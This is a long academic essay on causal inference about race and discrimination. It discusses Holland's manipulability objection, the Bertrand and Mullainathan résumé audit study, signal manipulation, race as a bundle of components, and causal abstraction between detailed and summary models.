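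In reply to a related complaint, Mossé and colleagues say that a constituent of race need not determine who belongs to a racial group. This fits Leavitt's white man in Brownsville. But neither this reply nor their points about racial meaning and passing show which correlates of race are not constituents of it. A thick constructionist who includes housing needs a reason to leave out musical taste, for example, which also differs between groups and has racial meaning. Without a limit, every correlate of race would count as a constituent, and a researcher could never draw an arrow from race to anything that happens at the same time.

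### Attached earlobes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give one argument for their second step, which starts from morality. Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. This is unfair, since she ought to judge applicants on academic grounds. But it lacks the special wrongness of rejecting someone for their sex, because attached earlobes mean nothing to anyone else. In a society that brought up people with attached earlobes to study the humanities and thought them unsuited to mathematics, rejecting someone for their earlobes would have that special wrongness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that being in the earlobe category would then consist partly in being treated as that type of person, and that the same must be true of sex.

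The example shows that the wrongness depends on how society treats people with the trait, but not that the treatment is part of the category. A doctor in the imaginary society could still tell who has attached earlobes by looking, without knowing anything about universities. A thin constructionist can say that the category is the trait, and that the rejection is seriously wrong because of the importance society has given the trait. This description gives the same moral verdict as one that includes the treatment in the category, so the verdict is no reason to prefer either.

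The example does count against equating discrimination with a direct effect. The graph has the same arrow from earlobes to admission in both societies, and the effect could be the same size, yet only one officer discriminates in the serious sense. Hu makes a similar point in the Phenomenal World essay. If employers called back more women named Katie than women named Claire, we would not suspect them of hostility to Claires, because Claires are not a social group.

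Measuring the effect may still be necessary, though not sufficient. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues this with Kohler-Hausmann's own example. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Putting a cape on a commoner would be a good way to find out whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently, though it would not show why Royals have their privileges or whether they should.

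Weinberger adds that an employer is normally free to reject someone out of plain dislike. A court applying a law against racial discrimination therefore has to distinguish rejection out of dislike from rejection because of race, which requires asking what the employer would have done if the applicant's race had been different. He concedes that this question makes no sense where changing someone's race would mean changing everything about them, but argues that there would then be no distinction between discrimination and plain dislike either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also need that distinction, since their officer with the childhood grudge is an example of plain dislike.

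## Attempts to keep race as a cause: perception, signals and bundles

Weinberger's defence of the causal approach depends on asking what an employer would have done if an applicant's race had been different. Many statisticians think this question has no answer. Holland gave the classic statement of their view in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), where he limited causes to things that could, at least in principle, be treatments in an experiment. He and the statistician Donald Rubin used the motto "no causation without manipulation".

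### Holland's rule and its critics

Holland compares three explanations of a woman's exam result: that she is a woman, that she studied, and that her teacher coached her. Coaching is a cause, because the teacher could have withheld it. Studying is a doubtful case, because it is unclear how an experimenter could make someone study or check that she had. Holland considers being a woman an attribute rather than a cause, and takes the first explanation to mean only that women did better than men.

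Holland defines the effect of a treatment t on a person u, compared with an alternative c, as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), the difference between the person's outcomes under the two. A woman has a result as a woman, but Holland thinks there is no result she would have had as a man, because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. On his view one of the two outcomes doesn't exist, so he calls an arrow from an attribute to an outcome "meaningless". It is not always obvious whether something is an attribute or a cause. Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might only mark people whose genes made them prone to lung cancer, but one of his critics pointed out that smokers who stop have lower rates of the disease.

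Clark and Madelyn Glymour answered in 2014 with a commentary titled "Race and sex are causes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, group them with Pearl among scholars who think an imagined intervention that simply sets a person's race is enough to define the effect of race.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, disputes two steps in Holland's argument. One is the assumption that anything without a well-defined effect in Holland's sense cannot be a cause. Holland accepted that a child's primary school results could not be a cause of her choice of secondary school, since nobody could assign results as a treatment. But results clearly affect that choice, if only because schools use them to decide whom to admit, so Marcellesi concludes that some causes fall outside Holland's framework.

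The other step is the claim that a person could not have been of another race. Holland infers this from the lack of any possible experiment, but many things could have been otherwise even though no experiment could make them so. Marcellesi also thinks such an experiment is possible in principle. Scientists could take embryos thirty days after conception, assign their biological features at random by genetic engineering, and assign their surroundings by swapping the embryos between mothers. Marcellesi admits that this would not assign race if races are groups of common descent, which is a large concession because many accounts of race rest on descent.

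Weinberger thinks that the embryo experiment would answer the wrong question anyway. A job applicant rejected last week does not want to know whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race, because in that life she might never have applied.

Participants in the debate conflate the claim that nobody can manipulate race with the claim that race cannot vary separately from a person's other features. Nobody can manipulate the moon's position, though it can vary separately from the moon's other features, while guild membership can be manipulated but cannot vary separately from a member's other features. Weinberger argues that only separability matters. If a person could not have been in another group without differing in every other way, it would make no sense to ask whether the group caused an outcome or was only evidence for it.

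### The résumé experiment

Some researchers change what an employer reads rather than anyone's race. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) took real résumés from job websites, removed the owners' identities, and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago so that nobody would recognise them. They sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality, adding details such as honours or language skills to the better ones.

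They then needed names that employers would read as Black or white, so they took the names most distinctive of each group from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979. They also asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, what race they would expect a person with that name to be. As a result, they dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are much more common among Black Americans but which many respondents did not read as Black names.

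Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried a Black name. They also assigned the postal addresses at random. Employers who called to arrange an interview reached a voice mailbox.

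| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés sent | 2,435 | 2,435 |
| Called back, all résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Called back, lower quality | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Called back, higher quality | 10.79% | 6.70% |

A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A better résumé raised it by 2.3 percentage points for white applicants and by 0.5 points for Black applicants, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. Most employers, 1,103 out of 1,323, called nobody back. Of the rest, 111 favoured the white names and 46 favoured the Black names, so some employers leaned the opposite way from the average.

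Bertrand and Mullainathan note several limits of their results. They measured invitations to interview, not jobs or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and Black Americans with distinctive names may not be typical of Black Americans in general. They also write that, strictly speaking, the effects concern how racial a name sounds. Because the names were assigned at random, we know that they caused the gap, but it is harder to say in what sense race did. Researchers have made at least four proposals about what the cause is in such a study.

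### Perceived race

In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed that the treatment is the decision maker's perception of race. For the résumé experiment the graph is simple:

name → race the employer perceives → callback

The treatment begins when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. The applicant's schooling and work history come earlier, so a researcher can hold them fixed without blocking any part of the effect. Holland's objection also no longer applies, because the same employer could have perceived a different race from the same file.

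Marcellesi objects that if we replace race with perceived race, it seems arbitrary not to replace work experience with perceived work experience. A defender can accept this and replace both, since employers do act on what they believe about an applicant's experience. Marcellesi also asks whose perception counts when many employers, or a whole committee, produce a wage gap. Weinberger agrees that this is a weakness, because we can recognise discrimination in callbacks without knowing how many people read the file.

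The third difficulty is what causes the perception. Suppose an employer pays workers of race A 30% less than equally good workers of race B, and tells the races apart by skin colour. If race causes nothing, the employer is responding to colour. When colour and race do not match, he will underpay some people who are not As and pay some As the full wage. Marcellesi thinks that this is discrimination by skin colour, not by race.

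Weinberger prefers to build accurate perception into the model, and accepts that on this view a white man whom an employer rejects after mistaking him for Black has not suffered racial discrimination. The legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes disagree, because they think the wrong lies in responding to the social meaning of race, whatever the person's "true" race is. The résumé experiment fits their view more easily, because most readers take its result as evidence of racial discrimination even though its applicants were fictional and had no race for anyone to perceive accurately.

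Weinberger's main objection is that perceived race can replace race in only part of a graph. In Pearl's model of hiring, race influences the decision both directly and through qualifications, because earlier discrimination can deny people the chance to gain them. The employer's perception can replace race on the direct path, but it cannot have caused qualifications the applicant already had. A modeller could add the perceptions of the applicant's teachers and past employers, but this would replace one variable with many, and the modeller would still need to say what connects them.

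### What a prosecutor perceives

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what a perception of race contains. Researchers who study prosecutors usually want to estimate this quantity:

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Y is the decision to bring charges, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white), and X is the rest of the file, such as the number of earlier arrests. E is the average over all cases. The formula makes it seem that a prosecutor perceives race separately from the rest of the file.

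They illustrate their doubt with an anthropologist who studies a society that believes in witches. She shows one group a woman with warts and a pointed hat who moves her lips and waves a stick. She shows a second group the same scene without the warts and hat. The first group sees a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the second sees a woman talking to herself and moving a branch, though the anthropologist might describe both groups as seeing the same movements.

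Some evidence suggests that race works similarly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychologists who found that people are more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. Other features also affect how people perceive race, since people in high-status clothes are more likely to be classed as white.

Arrest files pose the same problem. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two men, one Black and one white, were arrested in mostly Black Brownsville. The researcher has made the files otherwise identical to remove neighbourhood from the comparison. But if expectations about where people spend their time are part of perceiving race, the prosecutor will be surprised that the white man was there but not that the Black man was, so the same neighbourhood introduces a new difference between the files. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace X in the formula with a combined variable, DX,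 whose values are a Black man's record and a white man's record. They compare perceiving such a record to reading the word "effect", whose meaning does not come from the letter "e" interacting with the letters "ffect".

In an example with invented figures, a prosecutor knows that the police arrest Black people more readily, so he expects a Black man to have two earlier arrests and a white man to have one. He charges 40% of men whose records match his expectation, and the rate rises by 10 percentage points for each arrest above the number he expects. Among men with two earlier arrests, he therefore charges 40% of Black men and 50% of white men. On the usual reading, he discriminates against white men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that this conclusion requires a judgment about whether a prosecutor ought to read records in the light of how the police behave.

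Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the point to a 2022 study in which Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging, and they treated this separately from any discrimination by the police at the earlier stage of arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the stages cannot be separated so neatly, because past arrests helped to shape what prosecutors now believe about Black people.

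As with the Black and white applicants' diplomas, the same record can count differently for each race in the model, so the original quantity is still defined. But the argument weakens the inference from that quantity to discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think empirical tests of discrimination are possible, provided researchers state what they take race perception to include and which treatment they consider fair.

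The résumé experiment shows how much the first of these assumptions matters. Bertrand and Mullainathan treated social class as a rival explanation for their results, since employers might have rejected Black names because they inferred a lower class from them. They checked this using data on mothers' education and found little relation between a name's social background and its callback rate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite later studies in which Black names did trigger beliefs about class, and they would count such beliefs as part of perceiving race. If employers did infer class, the racial gap in callbacks would be partly spurious on Bertrand and Mullainathan's view and entirely an effect of perceived race on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's.

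### Race as several paths

The epidemiological literature often asks about health and income across a whole population, where no single decision maker perceives anything. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed in 2014 that researchers should treat race as a set of variables with separate paths. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, explain the idea as asking about interventions on factors that people can change, such as education or socioeconomic status, and about the paths by which racial classification influences outcomes. One such graph is:

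race → income → illness, together with race → illness

The treatment is income, not race. With invented figures for a disease, the calculation goes as follows.

| | High income | Low income | Overall rate of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% of people, 10% ill | 40% of people, 20% ill | 14% |
| Black | 30% of people, 14% ill | 70% of people, 24% ill | 21% |

If 60% of Black people had high incomes, the same share as among white people, and the rates of illness at each income stayed the same, 18% of Black people would be ill. The gap would shrink from seven percentage points to four. This calculation doesn't involve changing anyone's race, so Holland's objection doesn't apply to it.

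The calculation still assumes that changing everyone's income would not change the rates at each income level, an assumption Hu questions for police killings. It also does little to explain the remaining four points, which could come from stress, housing, medical treatment or anything else the researcher left out. If income is part of what race is, raising Black incomes also changes the category, but a government could still measure what happens to people's health.

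### A bundle of sticks

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) go further and treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of many elements. They suggest skin colour, dialect, religion, diet, wealth, neighbourhood, region of ancestry, social standing and several others. Some sticks are easier to change than others, and each study changes only one or a few. For the guild, this would mean drawing the licence, tools and attendance with their own arrows to hiring and leaving membership out:

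licence → hiring, tools → hiring, attendance → hiring

Each intervention then concerns something definite. In the résumé experiment the treatment is the name.

Weinberger objects that the metaphor does not explain why the researchers chose the names they did. Changing Emily to Anne would also change the name, but it would not signal a different race to an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to pick names that convey race, and they used a survey in Chicago to check that theirs did. This suggests that a name is a proxy for race and not a part of it. Sen and Wasow use the word "proxy" themselves, but a proxy is distinct from what it stands for. Like thick constructionists, they also give no rule for what belongs in the bundle.

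Their proposal works better for some sticks than for others. A study of whether landlords respond to an accent can be about the accent itself, and would be informative even if nobody agreed on whether dialect is part of race. But when a court has to decide whether an employer discriminated by race, an effect of names is relevant only if it reveals something about race.

### Signals of race

Weinberger's own proposal keeps race in the graph and has the researcher manipulate something that carries information about it:

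C → S → Y

C is the category (race, in the résumé experiment), S is a signal of the category (name), and Y is the outcome (callback). An ordinary intervention on S would remove its dependence on C, and a name that had nothing to do with race would be useless as a signal. In a signal manipulation, the researcher instead gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. She changes the name on a Black applicant's résumé to one he would plausibly have had if he were white, so the employer sees that name although the applicant is still Black.

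The proposal explains some otherwise puzzling features of such studies. Researchers can use different signals to measure the same effect, as long as the signals together account for the whole influence of race along the path in question. They also do not have to alter a signal, because they can study cases where something interrupts it. In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that police officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops by day, the officers are probably using race.

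Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Authentic paintings are worth more than near-perfect forgeries only because of how society values art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on its price, but a researcher can list the same painting as either one. Buyers care whether the painting is authentic, not just how it is listed. He argues that race can likewise be a social status distinct from the signs people use to detect it.

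A thick constructionist can object that Weinberger separates race from its signals only by relabeling parts of race as signals. If housing, schooling and speech are parts of race, as some accounts hold, he would have to change them all to make an applicant white. He would then face the same problem as in the Eddie Murphy example, where a white Murphy would have had a different life.

Weinberger takes up a version of this worry from Kohler-Hausmann, who describes a bad test of sex discrimination in which a man and a woman go to an interview in identical dresses. The researcher should have changed the clothes along with the sex, but it is unclear how far such changes should go. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words with her gestures and a woman spoke Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more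 than the real Clinton and wondered why he smiled so much. This does not show that Clinton's sex had done her no harm, since people read smiles differently in men and women. A better test might have had the man smile less, but a researcher who must adjust every gesture that people read in a gendered way can hold almost nothing fixed.

Weinberger concedes that in such cases the claim that someone's sex or race caused her treatment has no clear causal meaning. He replies that in many settings people see only a few signals. When an employer sees only a written application, for example, a researcher can change one signal and leave the rest the same.

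The reply seems right for paper applications. The renaming objection misses that an address on a résumé is only a record, like the tick in a box for race, so calling it a signal is consistent even with a thick account. The objection has more force for interviews, where the interviewer hears the applicant's way of speaking directly.

Even in narrow settings, researchers must choose which signals of race to vary. In Pearl's hiring model, qualifications also carry information about race, but Weinberger would leave them unchanged because he assumes that an employer may fairly consider them. Bertrand and Mullainathan made a similar choice about addresses. They assigned addresses at random, so résumés with Black and white names listed equally Black neighbourhoods on average. If they had matched the addresses to the names, they would have measured a different effect. Weinberger agrees that such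 choices are normative, and he does not think that signals can help to separate race from class.

### Withholding judgment

Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, proposes that it is reasonable to withhold judgment about whether race is a cause. The claim is about what we can know from the methods of causal inference, not about what race is. Its premises are that we should suspend judgment on a causal claim that is subject to many unmeasured confounders, and that every claim that race causes something is subject to many. Tolbert uses "confounding" broadly, to include two problems without a hidden common cause.

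One problem is a lack of positivity, since some social positions may contain no members of a racial group. Extreme regimes such as slavery in the American South used force to keep some combinations of race and social position empty. The United States today has rich Black neighbourhoods and poor white ones, but they can be scarce in a given region.

The other problem is that race, like total cholesterol, is ambiguous. "Black" covers both a recent immigrant from Nigeria, whom immigration rules may have selected for education, and a descendant of enslaved Americans whose family lost property over generations. Their incomes may differ greatly, so the effect of being Black on income is unclear. Using variables such as ancestry and immigration history might give more stable results, but those would be effects of the components, not of race.

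Tolbert also sees a dilemma for Haslanger, who holds that a group's place in a hierarchy is part of what makes it a race. The more rigid the hierarchy, the fewer members of a subordinated group reach privileged positions, and the harder it is to measure the effects of race. Someone who denies that the hierarchy is strong gets better comparisons but gives up part of what makes the groups races. Tolbert concludes that reducing inequality may help make causal questions answerable, and that reparations may therefore have an epistemic as well as a moral justification.

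The philosopher Daniel Malinsky objected that wealth and neighbourhood come after race, so a good study of race's total effect would not hold them fixed. Age and sex are more suitable controls, and there are old and young people of every race. Tolbert replies that on Haslanger's view wealth and neighbourhood also help to form races, so the arrows run both ways. But dating the variables can separate the two directions, as with social position. Malinsky's objection therefore seems to hold for total effects, while the lack of overlap between races remains a problem for direct effects.

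Agnosticism doesn't undermine the résumé experiment either, because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names and addresses at random and so created every combination of the two themselves. As with guild membership, ambiguity is a better reason to doubt the size of an effect than its existence.

### Basketball and bicycles

Suk and Lyu apply these ideas to exam questions. Testing experts flag a question when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A 1980s algebra question about basketball had the largest gap between the sexes of any question on the SAT, the American college admission test, with about 27% more boys than girls getting it right. A question on a 2019 algebra exam in New York required students to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have, which is hard for pupils who are still learning English, even if they are good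 at algebra.

Suk and Lyu follow Holland in refusing to ask how a girl would have answered as a boy. They borrow a method that James Robins and Thomas Richardson developed in 2010, which splits a treatment into components that act along different paths. Smoking, for example, splits into nicotine and everything else in a cigarette. For the bicycle question, being an English learner splits into knowledge of words and understanding of lessons:

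English learner ⇒ vocabulary → answer

English learner ⇒ understanding of lessons → algebra ability → answer

The double arrows mean that group membership completely fixes the component. The first path is unfair because the exam is supposed to test algebra, while Suk and Lyu count the second as legitimate. A school could change both components, by teaching pupils the prefixes "bi" and "tri" before the exam or by teaching them mathematics in their first language. The effect of vocabulary is the difference in correct answers when vocabulary changes and understanding of lessons stays the same.

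This differs from a signal manipulation in its purpose. Weinberger uses the name to learn about race, whereas Suk and Lyu want to know the effect of the component itself, because an exam board can rewrite a question but cannot change a pupil's sex.

For the basketball question, the relevant component is exposure to sports that boys mostly play, and Suk and Lyu assume that boys and girls do not differ in algebra ability. Their formula then compares boys and girls of equal ability. If 70% of boys and 55% of girls at some level of ability answer correctly, the effect of exposure at that level is 15 percentage points. A researcher who drew an arrow from sex to the answer would do the same subtraction and call the result the effect of sex. Only the assumptions justify calling it the effect of exposure instead, in particular the assumption that exposure is the only component unrelated to algebra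 that affects the answer.

The assumption that sex completely fixed exposure is also doubtful, even for the 1980s, when Suk and Lyu think it probably held, because some girls played basketball. If it did hold, the data would contain no girls with high exposure. That empty cell could be filled, unlike the guild's, because nothing in the definition of a girl prevents her from learning the rules of basketball. Suk and Lyu describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assign lessons on the rules. If girls who had taken the lesson still did worse than equally able boys who had taken it, unfamiliarity with the rules would not fully explain the gap.

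## Race as a higher-level variable

Researchers who study perceived race, or the components or signals of race, avoid putting race in the same graph as the things that may define it. They either replace race with another variable or hold that a name is only a sign of race. Mossé and colleagues instead keep race as a cause, accept whatever constituents a theory gives it, and put race and its constituents in two separate causal models. They attribute the difficulty to what they call the Single-Level Assumption, that one model has to contain every relevant variable.

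Their technique, causal abstraction, relates a detailed causal model of a system to a simpler model of the same system.

### Alignment and consistency

An alignment links the two models. It is a function τ that maps values of the detailed variables to values of the summary variables:

τ(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₖ = xₖ) = (Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₘ = yₘ)

An alignment can merge several values into one, combine several variables into one, or leave a variable out. For example, if a bird pecks at anything red, the cause of pecking is an object's shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) in the detailed model and its colour (red or blue) in the summary model. The alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, maps cyan and turquoise to blue, and leaves pecking unchanged.

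Since any function of this kind counts as an alignment, a modeller could just as well put crimson and cyan together. The test of a good alignment is causal consistency. Let I be an intervention in the detailed model. P_low^I stands for the probabilities that result there, and P_high^τ(I) for the probabilities that result in the summary model from the corresponding intervention. The alignment is consistent if, for every I,

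τ(P_low^I) = P_high^τ(I)

Suppose that the intervention I sets the shade to cyan. The bird does not peck, and the alignment maps this outcome to "blue, no peck". Translating the intervention first gives do(colour = blue), and carrying that out in the summary model also gives "blue, no peck". The two routes agree for all four shades, so the summary model is an abstraction of the detailed one. If the bird pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, do(colour = red) would have to produce both a peck and no peck, and no model with only two colours could be consistent.

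Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, gave a series of increasingly strict definitions of this kind, starting with one by Rubenstein and colleagues. They tightened that definition so that a convenient choice of probabilities could not hide a difference between the models.

### Why the definition no longer causes a contradiction

For the guild, one model now contains the three features and hiring, and the other contains membership and hiring. All eight combinations of features can occur, as can all four combinations of membership and hiring. Impossible combinations appeared only when one model contained both membership and the features. The definition of a member is now part of the alignment, which is not a causal arrow, so nobody has to imagine cutting it. Giving a non-member the features of a member makes her a member, as it should. The summary model may include other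 causes and effects of the category, but not its constituents.

Treating race as a higher-level variable rules out some questions. If neighbourhood helps to make up race, no model contains both, so nobody can ask for the effect of race with neighbourhood held fixed. For guild membership, the corresponding effect was undefined anyway. But Black and white families do live in the same neighbourhoods, and researchers compare them.

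Mossé and colleagues also use "modularity" narrowly, to mean independent fixability, which they distinguish from the requirement that one mechanism stay the same when another changes. Splitting the model in two ensures independent fixability, but it does not guarantee that employers would keep interpreting names and schools as they do now if the pattern of names and schools changed. Moving every Catholic's Mass to Saturday raised the same difficulty.

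### The guild's four results

The alignment τ for the guild sets C = 1 if at least two of the features equal 1, and C = 0 otherwise. Everyone agrees on this alignment, but it fails the test. Setting the features to 110, 101, 011 or 111 gives a chance of being hired of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.5, respectively. All four interventions translate to do(C = 1), which can have only one result in the summary model. The same problem arises for non-members, whose chances range from 0.1 to 0.4. Xia and Bareinboim point out in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of abstraction are not well defined when interventions with different effects correspond to a single summary intervention.

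A modeller can settle for approximate consistency, which requires only that the two sides of the equation differ by less than some amount ε. For an outcome such as being hired or not, the usual measure of the difference is just the gap between the two chances. Two summary models of the guild show what this allows:

| Summary model | Members | Non-members | Effect of membership | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
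| Uses group averages | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Makes the largest error as small as possible | 0.35 | 0.25 | 10 points | 15 points |

The model that is more accurate by this measure halves the effect of membership. In both models, the largest error is at least as big as the effect, so it would be hard to justify calling either one an abstraction.

The choice between such models is partly moral, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge. There are sixteen ways to go from a non-member's profile to a member's, with effects ranging from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 40 and averaging a gain of 20. Reporting the average assumes that the average experience is what matters. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw questioned that focus in 1989, arguing that the law should look to the experience of Black women to understand discrimination against women. Suppose a firm treats men and women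 alike, except that its interview rate is ten percentage points lower for Black women than for Black men. If a tenth of the female applicants are Black, being a woman lowers the interview rate by one point on average and by ten points at most.

Mossé and colleagues suggest the maximum or the geometric mean as alternatives to the average. The geometric mean requires positive numbers, so it would not work for the guild, where two of the sixteen changes make no difference to the chance of being hired and one lowers it.

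### Two alignments for one résumé

Mossé and colleagues model audit studies with one detailed model and two alignments that summarize it. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the detailed model contains all the attributes of an applicant that might matter to an employer, and many that don't. One alignment, taken from a theory of race, maps these attributes to a race. It uses ancestry and perhaps schooling, and ignores the applicant's birthday. The other alignment keeps only what is on the résumé. This loses no information that could affect the employer's response, because the employer sees only the résumé.

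Now take two résumés that differ only in the name, Greg or Jamal. Many different people could have sent each of them. Mossé and colleagues assign to each résumé the race that is most common among those people. If both alignments are consistent, changing the race, changing the person and changing the résumé all have the same effect on callbacks:

P(callback | do(Race = Black)) − P(callback | do(Race = white)) = P(callback | do(Résumé = Jamal's)) − P(callback | do(Résumé = Greg's))

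The experiment measured the right side, a gap of about three points. The left side is the effect of race, so under these assumptions the experiment also measured the effect of race.

The assumptions are stronger than they look, because the equation can hold exactly only if race has no effect. An employer who sees only the résumé must treat a white man called Jamal the same as a Black man called Jamal with the same résumé. But if the alignment with race is exactly consistent, all white applicants have one callback rate and all Black applicants have one callback rate. The white Jamal would then have the white rate because he is white, and the Black rate because employers treat him the same as the Black Jamal, so the two rates must be equal. This argument requires only that a white man called Jamal be possible, which he is on any account where a name alone doesn't determine a person's race.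 By the same reasoning, if race has an effect, the summary model's largest error is at least half the size of that effect.

One solution is to require consistency only on average across the people who actually exist, among whom white men called Jamal are rare. The other is to align the résumé with the race that an employer perceives, since everyone who sends Jamal's résumé looks the same to the employer. Mossé and colleagues' equation fits perceived race better than race itself. They say that their framework works for both, but they prefer race itself because American discrimination law refers to it.

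The most common race among possible senders also links a name to a race only weakly. If descent alone determines a person's race, the alignment with race leaves out the name, and changing Greg to Jamal changes nobody's race. Leavitt describes features such as names as more or less typical of a category. This is a claim about how the features are distributed or what people expect, not about how authentically Black or white anyone is. On that description, the experiment compares an applicant whose name is typical of one race with one whose name is typical of the other.

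### Greg to Jamal, or Harvard to Howard

An experimenter could also change the race that a résumé suggests by replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. This might change the callback rate by a different amount than changing the name would. Mossé and colleagues give a similar example for gender, in which changing Barnard, a women's college, to Columbia may have a different effect from changing Anne to Andrew. If changing the university and changing the name both count as do(Race = Black), the effect of race is ambiguous, like the effect of joining the guild.

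They reply that such ambiguity is common in causal inference. Someone who says that an experimenter changed an object from red to blue has not said whether it went from crimson to cyan or from scarlet to turquoise, and with a consistent alignment the exact shades make no difference. This holds for the bird, which treats all reds alike. Employers may not treat all applicants of one race alike, and the résumé experiment is some evidence that they don't, since a white name helped stronger résumés more than weaker ones. A modeller can handle this by adding résumé quality to the summary model, but only if the schooling and experience behind it are not constituents of race, and thick accounts tend to count them as constituents.

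Mossé and colleagues conclude that objections of this sort count against particular models, not against causal models of discrimination in general. The framework does make each assumption explicit enough to dispute. Still, showing that causal models of race are possible in principle would be of little use if every alignment that a constructionist found plausible turned out to be badly inconsistent.

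### When the alignment itself changes

Kohler-Hausmann raised a different worry, that if race is treated as a collection of features, changing the features may change how they make up race. Suppose an audit study sends employers in a city so many applications from men called Jamal that they come to think the name is more common among Black people than it is. The name would then contribute differently to race in that city, so the alignment between the features and race would have changed during the experiment.

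Mossé and colleagues answer with a comparison to virtual memory in computers. The operating system assigns each virtual address a program uses to a location in physical memory. This assignment depends on what the memory already contains, yet virtual memory is still a summary of physical memory. In the same way, the alignment for race could depend on how common each name is. They add that one can ignore this dependence in a small experiment, but perhaps not in a sweeping change of policy. The résumé experiment was presumably too small to change what a name meant.

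The comparison is less helpful for large changes. An operating system keeps a table that records which physical location each virtual address refers to at any moment. Nobody has such a table for race. If all Black Americans had the incomes of white Americans, the alignment might change, but a researcher could not say how.

Another objection is that the outcome may be part of race, in which case it does not belong in the summary model. Assigning a time to each variable resolves this for a single hiring decision, but not for a person's present employment. On Taylor's account, the summary model can have an arrow from race to employment at some later date, but not to present employment.

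### The child and the television series

Some critics of causal models think that claims of discrimination rest on constitutive explanation. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020) give the example of Oona, who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. "Because she is a child" is a good explanation, and it refers more to the norms that go with being a child than to the number of years since she was born.

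Mossé and colleagues find two causal questions in the example. The first is whether Oona could have watched the series if she had been an adult. Answering it requires changing more than her age, because her parents would also treat her differently. In terms of abstraction, an intervention gives her a new set of detailed features that the alignment maps to "adult". The second is whether she could have watched it if being a child had involved different norms. Here her age stays the same, and what it is to be a child changes.

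For race, the corresponding questions are whether an employer would have interviewed an applicant if she had been of another race, and whether he would have interviewed her if her race had consisted of something else. The first concerns attribute discrimination, which is worse treatment because of the category a person belongs to. The second concerns norm discrimination, which is worse treatment because of the norms that make the category what it is. If both questions are causal, critics who appeal to constitutive explanation are proposing a second causal notion of discrimination and are still working within causal models.

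The guild example shows that the second question can have a definite answer. Suppose the guild changes its rule to require both a licence and tools. An applicant who has a licence and attends meetings but owns no tools is then no longer a member, though her features are the same. An employer who hires 40% of members and 20% of non-members will now hire her with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. An employer who hires 40% of people with any two of the features and 20% of everyone else will still hire her with probability 0.4. Hiring data could not have distinguished these two employers under the old rule, but it can under the new one.

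Nobody can change the definition of a race by a vote, and past changes in definition usually came with other changes. When Americans stopped racializing Italians, the incomes, schooling and neighbourhoods of Italian families changed too, so comparing how employers treated them before and after would not isolate the effect of the new definition. The second question therefore makes sense for race but is hard to answer, for much the same reason that nobody can yet calculate with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive diagrams.

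### One race in many settings

Even an alignment that works for one group of employers might fail elsewhere. Tolbert, who recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, also defends a view called restricted racial realism. It starts from the premise that a scientific kind is real only to the extent that it supports stable generalisations. A relation between X and Y is stable if it is the same in every setting F, such as a country, a period or a population:

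P(Y | X, F) = P(Y | X)

Chemical elements come close to meeting this condition everywhere. Markets meet it only locally, since a rise in interest rates may depress house prices but hardly affect the price of a commodity. According to Tolbert, race also meets it only locally. Race may predict wealth reliably in the United States, but one cannot extend the prediction to another country without knowing that country's history. Racial categories also vary internally. In the United States, 41% of African immigrants have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 30% of the whole population, and African and Afro-Caribbean immigrants have less cardiovascular disease than African Americans.

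Mossé and colleagues agree that it is an open question whether any plausible alignment could be even roughly consistent across settings. They suggest that researchers might accept a looser fit for broad social explanations than for local ones. Tolbert also thinks that how much variation is acceptable depends on the purpose of the research, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The résumé experiment requires a category that worked similarly for employers who advertised in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, which Tolbert's view allows.

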